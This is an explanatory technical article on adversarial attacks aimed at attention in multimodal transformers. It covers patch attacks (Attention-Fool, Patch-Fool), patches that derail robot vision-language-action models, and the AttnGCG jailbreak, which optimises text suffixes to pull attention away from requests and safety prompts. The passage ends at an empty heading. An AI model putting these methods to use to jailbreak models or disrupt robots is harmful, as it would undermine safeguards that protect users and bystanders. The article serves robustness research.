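# Adversarial attacks that capture or suppress attention in multimodal transformers

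## How multimodal transformers allocate attention and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack is an input crafted to make a machine-learning model fail in a way that suits the attacker. Some of these attacks target the attention step of the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models. In this step, the model gives each piece of its input a share between 0 and 1, called an attention weight, which determines how much that piece contributes to the next stage of the computation. Multimodal language models, which take images, video or sound along with text, apply the same step to all of their input. An attacker can therefore try to increase the weight on misleading content in a picture, or reduce the weight on the part needed for the right answer.

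*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), describes both attention capture and attention suppression. Capture raises the attention going to content the attacker controls or prefers, while suppression lowers the attention going to content the model needs for the right answer. Attention here is a weighted average rather than something like a gaze, and much of what these attacks can and cannot do follows from the arithmetic of that average.

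### From a photograph to an answer

A user might give LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a street and ask, "What colour is the bus?" This model is a convenient example because its design is unusually plain. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder, a language model and a small network that connects the two.

The encoder is a Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. It flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by a learned matrix, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. LLaVA-1.5 uses images of 336 × 336 pixels and patches of 14 × 14, so the photograph becomes a 24 × 24 grid of 576 vectors. *Don't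 Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus visual tokens, gives the same count.

These vectors then pass through the encoder's 24 layers, where every patch can exchange information with every other. By the end, the vector for a patch of sky may carry information about the bus. An attacker who changes one corner of the photograph can therefore alter the vectors for all the other patches. The mixing also means that a heat map of attention over patches shows only roughly which pixels matter.

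A two-layer network then projects each of the 576 vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, producing a visual token. LLaVA-1.5 joins the visual tokens and the question's tokens into one sequence and feeds it to the language model, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. The language model in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). At the last position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each generated token becomes input for later ones, so one wrong word early on can lead to more errors later in the answer.

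In Qwen3-VL, a newer open model family from Alibaba, the connecting network merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) also describes the model's use of a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens inside the first three layers of the language model, so information from the image enters the language model more than once.

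Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which of the image's entry points into the model determines the answer. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue and sent the edited version through only some of the entry points. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers about that object changed when the edit entered only through the deeper layers, compared with 5% when it entered only at the input. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, an edit at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, and an edit at the deeper layers changed none. An attacker who alters the photograph changes what enters at every point. Attention measurements in such a model, however, have to account for the fact that a visual token in the fourth layer holds content that was not there at the input.

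### Query, key, value and head

The attention step itself comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. In each layer the model multiplies the vector of every token by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may read. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing it by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, gives the attention logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which yields weights that are all positive and add up to 1. Finally the model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

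softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Attention scores are divided by √d because dot products tend to grow with the vectors' number of dimensions, d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the slopes that training follows, nearly vanish. Attackers often follow gradients too, so they have the same problem in that region.

Each such computation, with its own three matrices, is called an attention head. The first transformer ran 8 heads side by side in each layer. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists 36 layers with 32 heads each for Qwen3-VL-8B, or 1,152 separate sets of attention weights. To measure "the attention on the bus", a researcher therefore has to choose which layers, heads and query tokens to count, or average over them. Two papers that choose differently may report different results for the same attack.

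Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Those tokens get a weight of 0, so no token can attend to what comes after it. When the image comes before the question, the visual tokens cannot attend to the question. The question and answer tokens can attend to the image, so an altered image can affect the answer through the keys and values of its visual tokens.

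### One sequence or separate cross-attention

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL put image and text in one sequence. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) calls this token insertion and describes it as the dominant design. The older alternative keeps the image out of the text sequence and adds cross-attention layers to the language model for reading it. In these layers, the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). *Flamingo*, an early large model of this kind, added such layers and left most of its language model unchanged. Before those layers read the image, a module called the Perceiver Resampler turns a grid of visual features of any size into a fixed number of tokens (*Flamingo*, 2022), so an attacker's patch has no visual token of its own.

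For an attacker, the important difference between token insertion and cross-attention is which tokens share a softmax. With token insertion, a single softmax runs over image and text together, so a visual token that gains weight can take it from the words of the question or from the system's instructions. In a plain cross-attention layer, the softmax runs only over the visual tokens of one image, so a patch can only take weight from other patches. The layer then adds its result to that of a separate text-only attention layer, whose weights don't depend directly on the image. These differences follow from the formulas Böhle and colleagues give for the two designs. An attack on cross-attention can still affect the text tokens, because the sum carries the corrupted visual information into them, and with it into their queries and keys in later layers.

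Token insertion and cross-attention also differ in two ways that matter for attacks. Token insertion updates the visual tokens in every layer, whereas cross-attention models generally leave the encoder's output unchanged and only compute new keys and values from it. In the cross-attention version that Böhle and colleagues study, a text token also attends only to the most recent image, while token insertion lets it attend to all earlier images. A malicious image early in a long conversation therefore stays directly readable with token insertion, but in the cross-attention version it can act only through information that text tokens have already taken from it.

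### Four tokens and a fixed total

To see how shifting a logit changes attention, suppose that one head, for one query, attends to four tokens with equal logits, so each gets a weight of 0.25. An attacker then raises or lowers the logit of token A by 3.

| Change | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logit of A raised by 3 | 0.87 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
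| Logit of A lowered by 3 | 0.016 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.328 |

A's weight jumps to 0.87 because softmax exponentiates the logits, and e³ is about 20, so A now holds 20 of 23 parts. Since the weights must add up to 1, capture always takes weight from other tokens. In this example, the weights of B, C and D all shrink by the same factor, whether or not the attacker intends it. In suppression, the attacker lowers A's weight, and the freed weight spreads over the remaining tokens in proportion to what they already had. Very often, much of it goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a large share although it carries little information about the question. An attacker can also suppress A without changing its logit by raising B's, so the same attack both captures and suppresses attention.

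Capturing attention is harder in a long sequence than in the four-token example because the softmax denominator has more terms. Among 576 tokens with equal logits, each has a weight of about 0.0017, and raising one logit by 3 increases that token's weight to only 0.034. An attacker would need to raise the logit by roughly 8.3 to reach a weight of 0.87. Real logits are not equal, so these figures are only a rough guide.

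An attention weight affects the head's output only through the value vector it multiplies. In a simplified example, each value vector is a single number, and B, C and D have the value 1. If A also has the value 1, the head's output is 1 both before and after the capture, even though A's share of the attention rises from a quarter to nearly all of it. If A has the value 0, the output falls from 0.75 to 0.13. The attention map is the same in both cases, which is a simple reason to doubt that a striking map explains a wrong answer.

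An attacker also cannot change a token's attention weight independently of its value. The model computes the token's query, key and value from the same vector, so any change to the pixels tends to change all three. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) examined gradients in transformers for image classification and object detection. In most layers, the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that runs through the values. A standard gradient attack on such a model will therefore work mainly by changing what the tokens contribute, and will do little to change how much attention they get.

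### Attention as target, as guide and as symptom

Papers that bring attention into an attack use it in quite different ways, and the evidence they offer differs accordingly.

An attacker can optimise attention directly. In Attention-Fool, Lovisotto and colleagues trained an image patch to raise the average logit between all queries and the patch's key, usually while also training it to cause a wrong label. Patch-Fool, which Fu and colleagues published in the same year, has a similar aim but targets the attention weights after the softmax.

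An attacker can also use attention to decide where to place a perturbation. Patch-Fool does this too, putting the adversarial content in the patch that draws the most attention in the clean image. The two uses are easy to separate. Lovisotto and colleagues fixed the location in advance, and when they compared their method with Patch-Fool, they turned off its location selection so that they were comparing only the two objectives. An attack that uses attention only to choose a location may succeed without changing attention at all.

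Some attacks shift attention without being designed to. Lovisotto and colleagues report that Gu, Tresp and Qin used a conventional patch attack and found that it misled the model's attention to the patch. This is a correlation, so the shift may have caused the wrong prediction, or the same corrupted vectors may have caused both. An attack that optimised only attention would be more informative, because a failure would be harder to attribute to another part of the objective, though it would still change the values as well.

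### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small, optimised change δ to the input. Attackers usually limit its size so that people won't notice it, and they write the limit as a bound on its norm, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p determines how size is measured. Setting p = ∞ lets every pixel value change by up to ε, while p = 0 lets only a few pixels change, but by any amount.

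In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker replaces a small region of the image with any content they choose, without trying to hide the change. Lovisotto and colleagues tested image classifiers with a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, about 0.5% of the area. The patch covered exactly one of the squares into which the model divided the image, so the attacker directly controlled the pixels behind one token and could affect the other tokens only indirectly.

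To find a good perturbation, the attacker defines a loss, a number that measures how close the model is to the intended failure. Jain and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which push the output away from the true answer, from targeted ones, which push it towards an output the attacker chooses ("blue", for the red bus). The usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that pushes the model towards the failure, clips the values to the permitted range, and repeats. For an attack on attention, the loss includes a term for the logits or the weights.

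An attacker needs access to a model's internals to target its attention weights directly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when a commercial system contains a vision encoder that anyone can download. Without internal access, the attacker can't compute the target's attention weights, so they have to build an attention-based attack on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one. Of the 65 works for which Jain and colleagues tabulate the empirical details, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and the other 9 mix these. White-box attacks typically have the highest success rates, and Jain and colleagues interpret their results as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability.

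The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated test. It depends on which attempts are counted and what qualifies as success. Suppose a classifier labels 85 of 100 clean images correctly and, under attack, labels only 5 of those 85 correctly and none of the other 15. Its robust accuracy, the figure that Lovisotto and colleagues report, is 5%. The attack success rate is 95% if every wrong label counts, and 94% if only the 85 images that the model originally labeled correctly are included. The rate could be far lower for a targeted attack with the same outputs, because the model must give the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted the model to call a bus blue and the model wrongly calls it green, the attack has failed.

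## Why one small image patch can draw most of the attention

To draw most of the attention in an image of hundreds of tokens, a patch needs a logit lead of 6 or 8 over the other tokens for nearly every query at once. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the geometry of trained vision transformers makes this fairly easy, even for a patch covering 0.5% of the image, and they built the Attention-Fool attack to exploit that geometry.

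### One key among the queries

Within an attention head, queries and keys are lists of numbers of the same length, so both can be plotted as points in one space. In the heads that Lovisotto and colleagues plotted, the queries form one tight cluster and the keys form another, with a wide gap between them. If all the queries lie in roughly the same direction, moving a key in that direction improves its match with all of them.

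A two-dimensional example is enough to show the effect. Every query is at (2, 2), and 196 keys, one for each patch of a 224 × 224 image, are at (−1, −1). If we leave out the division by √d, every logit is 2 × (−1) + 2 × (−1) = −4, so every key gets 1/196 of the attention. The attacker then moves one key towards the queries.

| Position of the moved key | Its logit | Its attention weight |
|---|---|---|
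| (−1, −1) | −4 | 0.5% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 67% |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 94% |

At (0.5, 0.5), the moved key's score is 6 higher than the others'. Since e⁶ is about 403, its weight is about 403 times that of each of the other 195 keys, which gives it 403/598, or about 67%, of the attention. The key is still some distance from the queries, but it only has to match them better than the other keys do, and those match badly. With the usual division by √2, the two higher weights would be 26% and 59%, so the scaling weakens the effect without removing it.

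The effect depends heavily on the separation between queries and keys. When they are intermingled, a key that moves towards some queries moves away from others. For example, if half the queries were at (−2, −2) instead, moving the key to (0.5, 0.5) would lower its logit for those queries from 4 to −2, and its weight would drop to almost nothing.

### Large weights, many dimensions and off-centre inputs

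Lovisotto and colleagues then used a simulation with random vectors to test when a small change to one token is enough to capture most of the attention. The attacker could change the token by at most ε in each coordinate, and succeeded if the token's key received an attention weight of at least 0.99 from at least 95% of the queries. The attacker needed a smaller ε when the projection weights were larger, the embedding dimension was higher, or the mean of the inputs was further from zero.

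The query and key projection matrices scale the effect of any change the attacker makes to the token. In the example above, doubling both matrices quadruples every logit, so a lead of 6 becomes 24.

Extra dimensions help the attacker because each one adds to the dot product. In the example, moving the key by 1.5 in one coordinate adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to its logit before scaling. Doing this in all 64 coordinates gives a lead of 192, and dividing by √64 = 8 still leaves 24. If an attacker can shift every coordinate, the lead before scaling grows in proportion to the dimension, while the divisor grows only with its square root.

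The queries and keys form separate clusters when the token vectors have a nonzero mean μ. The model computes both from the same token vectors, so if those vectors average to zero, the queries and keys do too, and the clusters share a centre. Otherwise, the clusters centre on two different projections of μ. Lovisotto and colleagues used projections of equal size w and opposite sign, which puts the centres 2w|μ| apart in each coordinate, with a spread of w within each cluster. Increasing w scales the gap and the spread equally, so the size of the gap relative to the spread depends only on μ.

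This simulation is designed to favour the attacker, and real models may not resemble it, but there are decent reasons to think they do. The normalisation layers before attention usually allow a non-zero mean, and many implementations add separate biases to queries and keys, which has a similar effect. Training also enlarges the projections. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard Vision Transformer, the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices (the most it can stretch a vector) was 61 after training, compared with 0.8 before. In the sixth layer it was 4.8, so this condition holds much more strongly in some layers than in others.

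### Why an ordinary gradient attack misses the weakness

Projected gradient descent often misses this weakness, despite its size, because the gradient through the values and the gradient through the attention weights differ by a factor of about 20. A head's output is a product of weights and values, so its derivative has one term for each, and the term for the weights has to pass through the softmax.

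When a token has attention weight a, the slope of that weight with respect to the token's own logit is a(1 − a). At a weight of 0.5%, the slope is about 0.005, and raising the logit by 1 increases the weight to only about 1.3%. The weight grows much faster after several more increases of that size, but the gradient at the starting point reflects almost none of that growth. The slope is also tiny when the weight is near 1. An attack that follows the gradient of the classification loss therefore mostly changes the value vectors rather than the attention weights.

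The factor of 20 is typical, but some layers depart from it a lot. In the last layer of ViT-T, a small Vision Transformer, the gradient through the attention weights was 44% as large as the gradient through the values, and in ViT-B it was 25%. An ordinary attack can exploit attention in these layers to some extent.

Attention-Fool avoids the softmax by maximising the patch key's average logit. It combines heads and layers with a smooth maximum, log Σ eˣ, so the optimisation can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to shift. A second version uses only the class token's query. The class token is an extra token in which the model collects evidence for its label.

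Before computing the logits for this objective, Lovisotto and colleagues rescale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1. This step is essential, because the attack reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1% with rescaling but left it at 81.6% without. Someone who tested only the unscaled version could easily have concluded that the model was robust.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) maximises the attention weights after the softmax, summed over heads and queries, together with the classification loss, so its objective still suffers from the softmax's small gradients. In the comparison by Lovisotto and colleagues, ViT-B retained 17.5% accuracy against the Patch-Fool objective and 0.1% against the class-token version of Attention-Fool. DeiT-B, which has the same design but a different training recipe, retained 52.9% and 13.1%.

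That comparison leaves out how Patch-Fool chooses which patch to perturb. When Fu and colleagues let it choose a single patch, 1/196 of the image, DeiT-S was 16 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50, a convolutional network with no attention layers. Under a small perturbation spread over the whole image, DeiT-S had been almost 19 points more accurate. The whole-image perturbation changed the attention maps little, while Patch-Fool changed them a lot, which is consistent with earlier tests having missed a weakness specific to attention.

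### How much the attention objective adds

Lovisotto and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a patch in the top left corner. The table gives the percentage that each model still labelled correctly. Both attacks use momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps. The Attention-Fool columns show results for the class-token version. The patch measures 16 × 16 pixels in every column except the last.

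| Model | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attention-Fool | Attention-Fool, 8 × 8 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.7 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 50.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 | – |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 51.2 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 65.3 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 | – |

In a widely cited result, a patch covering 0.5% of the image reduced ViT-T's accuracy to 0%, but the ordinary attack, which has no attention objective, did the same. When the attack uses momentum, most of the loss in accuracy occurs even without the attention objective. Adding the objective strengthens the attack most on ViT-B with 384-pixel images, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the area, but makes almost no difference on DeiT-B at that resolution. Shrinking the patch to 8 × 8 pixels restores much of the accuracy.

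ResNet-50 kept 49% accuracy under the ordinary attack, more than any of the transformers. Some of that advantage was due to the patch being in the corner. With the patch in the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 31%, below that of DeiT-B at the higher resolution, while most of the transformers did about as badly as before.

Attention-Fool was also less useful when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. With momentum, it raised the targeted success rate on DeiT-B from 75.2% to 77.1% but lowered the rate on ViT-B at 384 pixels from 23.8% to 22.4%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two parts of the loss need a different balance in targeted attacks. Another plausible reason is that a targeted attack needs the patch's value vector to carry evidence for the chosen label, which drawing attention to the patch does not ensure.

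The case for attention is much stronger on DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. Here the attack aimed to make the detector miss objects, and its attention objective covered only the first transformer layer. The measure was mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the right objects in the right places. On 100 images, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the area had these effects:

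| DETR version | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attention objective only | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 backbone | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 backbone | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

Only one of the four detector versions fell below 3% mAP, but an objective that ignored the detector's output did more damage than the ordinary attack on all four, even though the evaluation disregarded objects mostly hidden by the patch. With a 48 × 48 patch, this objective no longer did more damage than the ordinary attack on the two ResNet-50 versions.

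Lovisotto and colleagues also replaced the one attacked token, out of at least 625, with its counterpart from the clean image. For the ResNet-101 version, mAP rose back to 48.9 after the combined attack but was only 33.4 after the ordinary attack. The damage from Attention-Fool thus came almost entirely through that one token. As they describe the test, however, it replaces a whole unit of the convolutional network's output, from which the transformer computes both the key and the value, so it doesn't show how much of the damage the attention weight caused on its own.

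### What still holds for newer vision encoders

Multimodal models now mostly use encoders such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, but the attention step has stayed much the same. *VIP* (2025) describes scaled dot-product attention in CLIP and EVA-CLIP, and manipulates it to restrict the information that chosen image tokens pass on. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents an attack on attention-based vision models that does not depend on their downstream task.

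A newer design called differential attention computes two attention maps and subtracts one from the other to cancel attention to irrelevant content. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with DiffCLIP, a version that uses this design. Even so, attacks on DiffCLIP, including patch attacks, generally succeeded at least as often as those on CLIP. The gap was widest on datasets with few classes and narrowed on ImageNet.

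When one attention map is subtracted from another, most of a perturbation's effect cancels if it moves both maps in the same direction, but the changes add up if it moves them in opposite directions. With equally sensitive maps and a subtraction weight of 0.8, the combined change is 0.2 times that of one map when they move together and 1.8 times when they move in opposite directions. Stacking many such layers dampened small perturbations, but the protection faded as the attacker was allowed larger ones.

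Patches still work on a CLIP-type encoder, but these results don't show that they work by moving a key towards a cluster of queries. The attacks used standard objectives, and Takahashi and colleagues measured success rates and sensitivity rather than the positions of queries and keys.

The cluster account also does not extend to deformable transformers, which compute pointers to a few relevant places in the image instead of comparing every query with every key. Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that attacks on conventional vision transformers did not transfer to this design. They succeeded by attacking the pointers instead, using one patch to redirect attention to a second patch that contained the adversarial noise.

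### Patches in front of robots

These attacks can also be carried out in the physical world against vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and produce movements for a robot. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the usual layout, in which a language model processes visual and text tokens together and outputs an action. The attacker's patch can be a printed sticker anywhere in the camera's view.

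In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use an objective that explicitly trains the patch to capture attention. They run the model with and without the patch and compare how the instruction's tokens distribute their attention over the image. The objective counts only the text tokens that already attend most to the image. It rewards extra attention to the patch, penalises extra attention elsewhere, and requires the patch's gain to exceed the largest gain of any other visual token by a margin. Other parts of the loss push the patched image's features away from those of the clean image and associate the patch with words such as "put" and "left".

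Lu and colleagues optimised the patch on OpenVLA, an open robot model that combines DINOv2 and SigLIP features, and tested it on models whose internals the attack did not use. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the patch cut the success rate of OpenVLA-oft-w, a fine-tuned relative of OpenVLA, from 98.25% to 5.75%. A second patch, optimised on real-world footage, cut it to 40.25%. The patches were far less effective on π0, which has a different architecture and training data. Its success rate fell from 92% to 86% with the first patch and to 83.5% with the second. In a small trial with a physical robot, the researchers tried three tasks three times each, and every attempt with the patch failed.

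Their ablation suggests that capturing attention accounts for little of this effect. On another fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, the task success rate was 61.5% under the full attack and 62.5% without the attention objective, a difference of four episodes out of 400 (100 in each of four task groups). Removing the feature-space objectives raised the success rate to 85.75%. The attention objective may contribute little because it uses attention shares computed after the softmax, which Lovisotto and colleagues had advised against, though nobody appears to have tested a logit version on these robots.

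The patch is also roughly ten times larger, as a share of the image, than the ones in Attention-Fool, covering about 5% by default. The robot still succeeded in 79.75% of episodes when the patch covered 3% of the image, and in 20.75% when it covered 10%.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the first frames of a task and cannot change the patch afterwards. The attacker uses an attention map from the last of those frames to choose where to put the patch, then optimises it to move the centre of attention for the nouns in the instruction as far as possible from its original position. A second term in the objective encourages abrupt changes in the robot's direction. The attention may end up anywhere, so the attack is closer to suppression than to capture.

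With 40 observed frames, the attack made OpenVLA models fail in 72% to 90% of episodes, depending on the task group, compared with 53% to 62% for the best earlier patch attack under the same restriction. With only 10 frames, the advantage disappeared in one of the four groups. Wang and colleagues treat the displacement of attention as a proxy for a change in how the model connects words to objects, and do not claim that it explains the robot's decision.

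Other attacks on robots do not optimise for attention. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) maximises the distance between the correct action and the action under attack. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) disrupts the internal representations a robot model uses to generate its movements. The attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by moving the same patch to it. In tests on five robot policies, the attack transferred to models the attacker could not inspect.

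In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) put a patch about 2–3 cm wide on the gripper of a robot controlled by π0. π0 produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps, and their attack corrupts only the first step. The patch made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 3.7% for a random patch of the same size. In five episodes they examined closely, the gripper closed after about 4 control steps on average, long before it was near the object. Without the patch, it closed after about 46. A patch optimised on π0 barely worked on its successor, π0.5.

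That objective has no term for attention. The patch may still draw attention as a side effect, as the conventional patch attack by Gu, Tresp and Qin did. A bright spot on an attention map would therefore be weak evidence of how such an attack works.

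## The AttnGCG attack on the attention of language models

In their survey, Jain and colleagues argue that capturing or suppressing attention can derail a multimodal model's reasoning and prevent it from combining images and text correctly. For the manipulation of attention, they cite *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. AttnGCG is a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with a harmful request its safety training would normally lead it to refuse. Wang and colleagues used only text inputs and measured whether a model complied, not whether it reasoned correctly. Their results support one part of the survey's claim, that an attacker can optimise attention directly and may gain something by it, but they provide no evidence about images or reasoning.

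Jain and colleagues also cite *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) as a demonstration that explicitly targeting attention can steer a model's output. The attack alters a photograph slightly so that a model describes something else, such as two boys playing baseball instead of a bird in a park. The researchers assume no access to the model under attack, so they optimise the photograph on a public model such as CLIP. CLIP turns images and texts into embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when the contents match. The attack takes a weighted average of the embeddings of the altered image and its caption. It then uses projected gradient descent to adjust the image so that this average moves closer to the average for a target image and caption and further from the average for the original pair. At each step, a captioning model writes a new caption for the altered image,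 which the attack uses in the next step.

This objective compares embeddings and has no term for attention logits or weights. The altered image may well shift attention as a side effect, but the attack does not target attention. Elsewhere in the survey, Jain and colleagues more accurately describe it as an attack on the semantic correlations between images and text. The attack is also much weaker on models like LLaVA than the survey's figure of "up to 98%" suggests. Xie and colleagues reached a targeted success rate of 98.4% on ViECap, a captioning system built on the old language model GPT-2, but 14.5% on LLaVA-7B and 12.3% on LLaVA-13B.

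Neither citation shows an attacker deliberately shifting attention inside a multimodal model. AttnGCG's inclusion in the survey is a bit surprising, since Jain and colleagues exclude attacks tested only on text-only models. Wang and colleagues also tried their attack on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which accept images. That could justify including it, but they sent these models only text, and the attack almost never worked.

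### Adding attention to a jailbreak objective

AttnGCG extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. The input to the model has three parts: a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions (which some models lack), the attacker's request, and an adversarial suffix. The suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, that the attacker optimises and appends to the request.

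An attacker can change an image's pixel values by small amounts, but can't do the same with text because tokens are discrete. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist the replacement tokens that it estimates would reduce the loss most at each position in the suffix. It then computes the exact loss for a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

The loss in GCG measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement, the target:

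L_target = −log p(target | system prompt, request, suffix)

A model that starts to agree will often go on to answer the request. But sometimes it refuses after an agreeable opening, so a low target loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues wanted an objective that also used what happens inside the model.

They chose an attention score, which they compute in the model's last layer. Let W_ij be the attention weight that token i of the target reply gives to token j of the input. The score of a part P of the input is the average of these weights over all tokens of the target reply, O, and all tokens of that part:

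s_P = (1 / (|O| · |P|)) Σ_{i∈O} Σ_{j∈P} W_ij

The definition does not specify how to combine the layer's attention heads. The score is also an average per token, which can be misleading because the part of the prompt with the higher score may receive less attention in total. For example, if a 10-token request has a score of 0.04 and a 20-token suffix has a score of 0.025, the request has the higher score but receives only 40% of the attention, while the suffix receives 50%.

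AttnGCG adds the suffix's score to the loss with a negative sign, so that more attention to the suffix means a lower loss:

L = w_t · L_target − w_a · s_suffix

The two weights w set the balance between the terms. AttnGCG is a capture attack, and any loss of attention to the request or the system prompt occurs because the softmax outputs have a fixed sum.

Wang and colleagues kept the target loss because attention to the suffix does not determine what the model will write. If the request receives too little attention, the model may agree and then produce something irrelevant. The target loss ties the reply to the request. A test on Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, fits this reasoning, since the success rate rose from 64% to 75% and then fell to 67% as the weight of the attention term increased.

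The attention term uses weights after the softmax, as Patch-Fool does, so it has the same problem of very small gradients. The problem is probably less severe here because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate token substitutions, then chooses among them by their actual loss.

### The idea of distracting the model

Wang and colleagues added the attention term because of a pattern they saw in ordinary GCG. When they ran that attack on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the success rate rose along with the model's attention to the suffix. Attention to the request and the system prompt tended to fall, mainly early in the attack. They concluded that the suffix draws the model's attention away from its safety instructions and from a harmful request that would otherwise trigger a refusal.

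Distraction from safety instructions can't explain most of the results. In the main experiments, six of the seven models had no system prompt, so the suffix had no such instructions to distract them from. Only Mistral-7B had a system prompt, and AttnGCG improved on GCG by just one percentage point on that model. Distraction from the request could still explain the results, since a model can learn in training to refuse certain requests without any system prompt.

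Wang and colleagues later repeated the test on three Llama models with the standard Llama-2 system prompt and a longer optimisation. The average success rate was 45.7% for GCG and 50.3% for AttnGCG. Most of the improvement came from Llama-2-7B, which gained 11 points, while Llama-2-13B gained 2 and Llama-3-8B gained 1. If distraction from the system prompt were the main mechanism, the attention term should help more when there is a system prompt. On average, it helped slightly less than it had on the same models without one.

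### Results on seven open models

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and optimised a separate suffix for each request on each model. They judged the replies with a keyword test and a stricter test using GPT-4. An attack passed the keyword test if the start of the reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. It passed the GPT-4 test only if the reply did what the request asked. The table shows success rates by the GPT-4 test.

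| Model | GCG | AttnGCG | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 58% | 10 |
| Llama-2-13B | 47% | 51% | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 45% | 3 |
| Gemma-2B | 73% | 81% | 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 63% | 75% | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 95% | 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83% | 89% | 6 |
| Mean | 64.3% | 70.6% | 6.3 |

AttnGCG's mean success rate over the seven models is 70.60%, and its highest is 95%. The survey's table incorrectly presents the mean as a maximum ("up to 70.60%").

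By the keyword test, the mean rose less, from 74.1% to 78.0%. The two tests differ because some replies don't start with a refusal phrase, but the model refuses later or answers incompletely. The gap between the tests shrank from 9.8 points under GCG to 7.4 under AttnGCG, and from 23.5 to 15.5 on the two Gemma models. This gives some support to the new objective, which was meant to avoid replies that begin with agreement but don't fulfil the request.

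### How much the gains show

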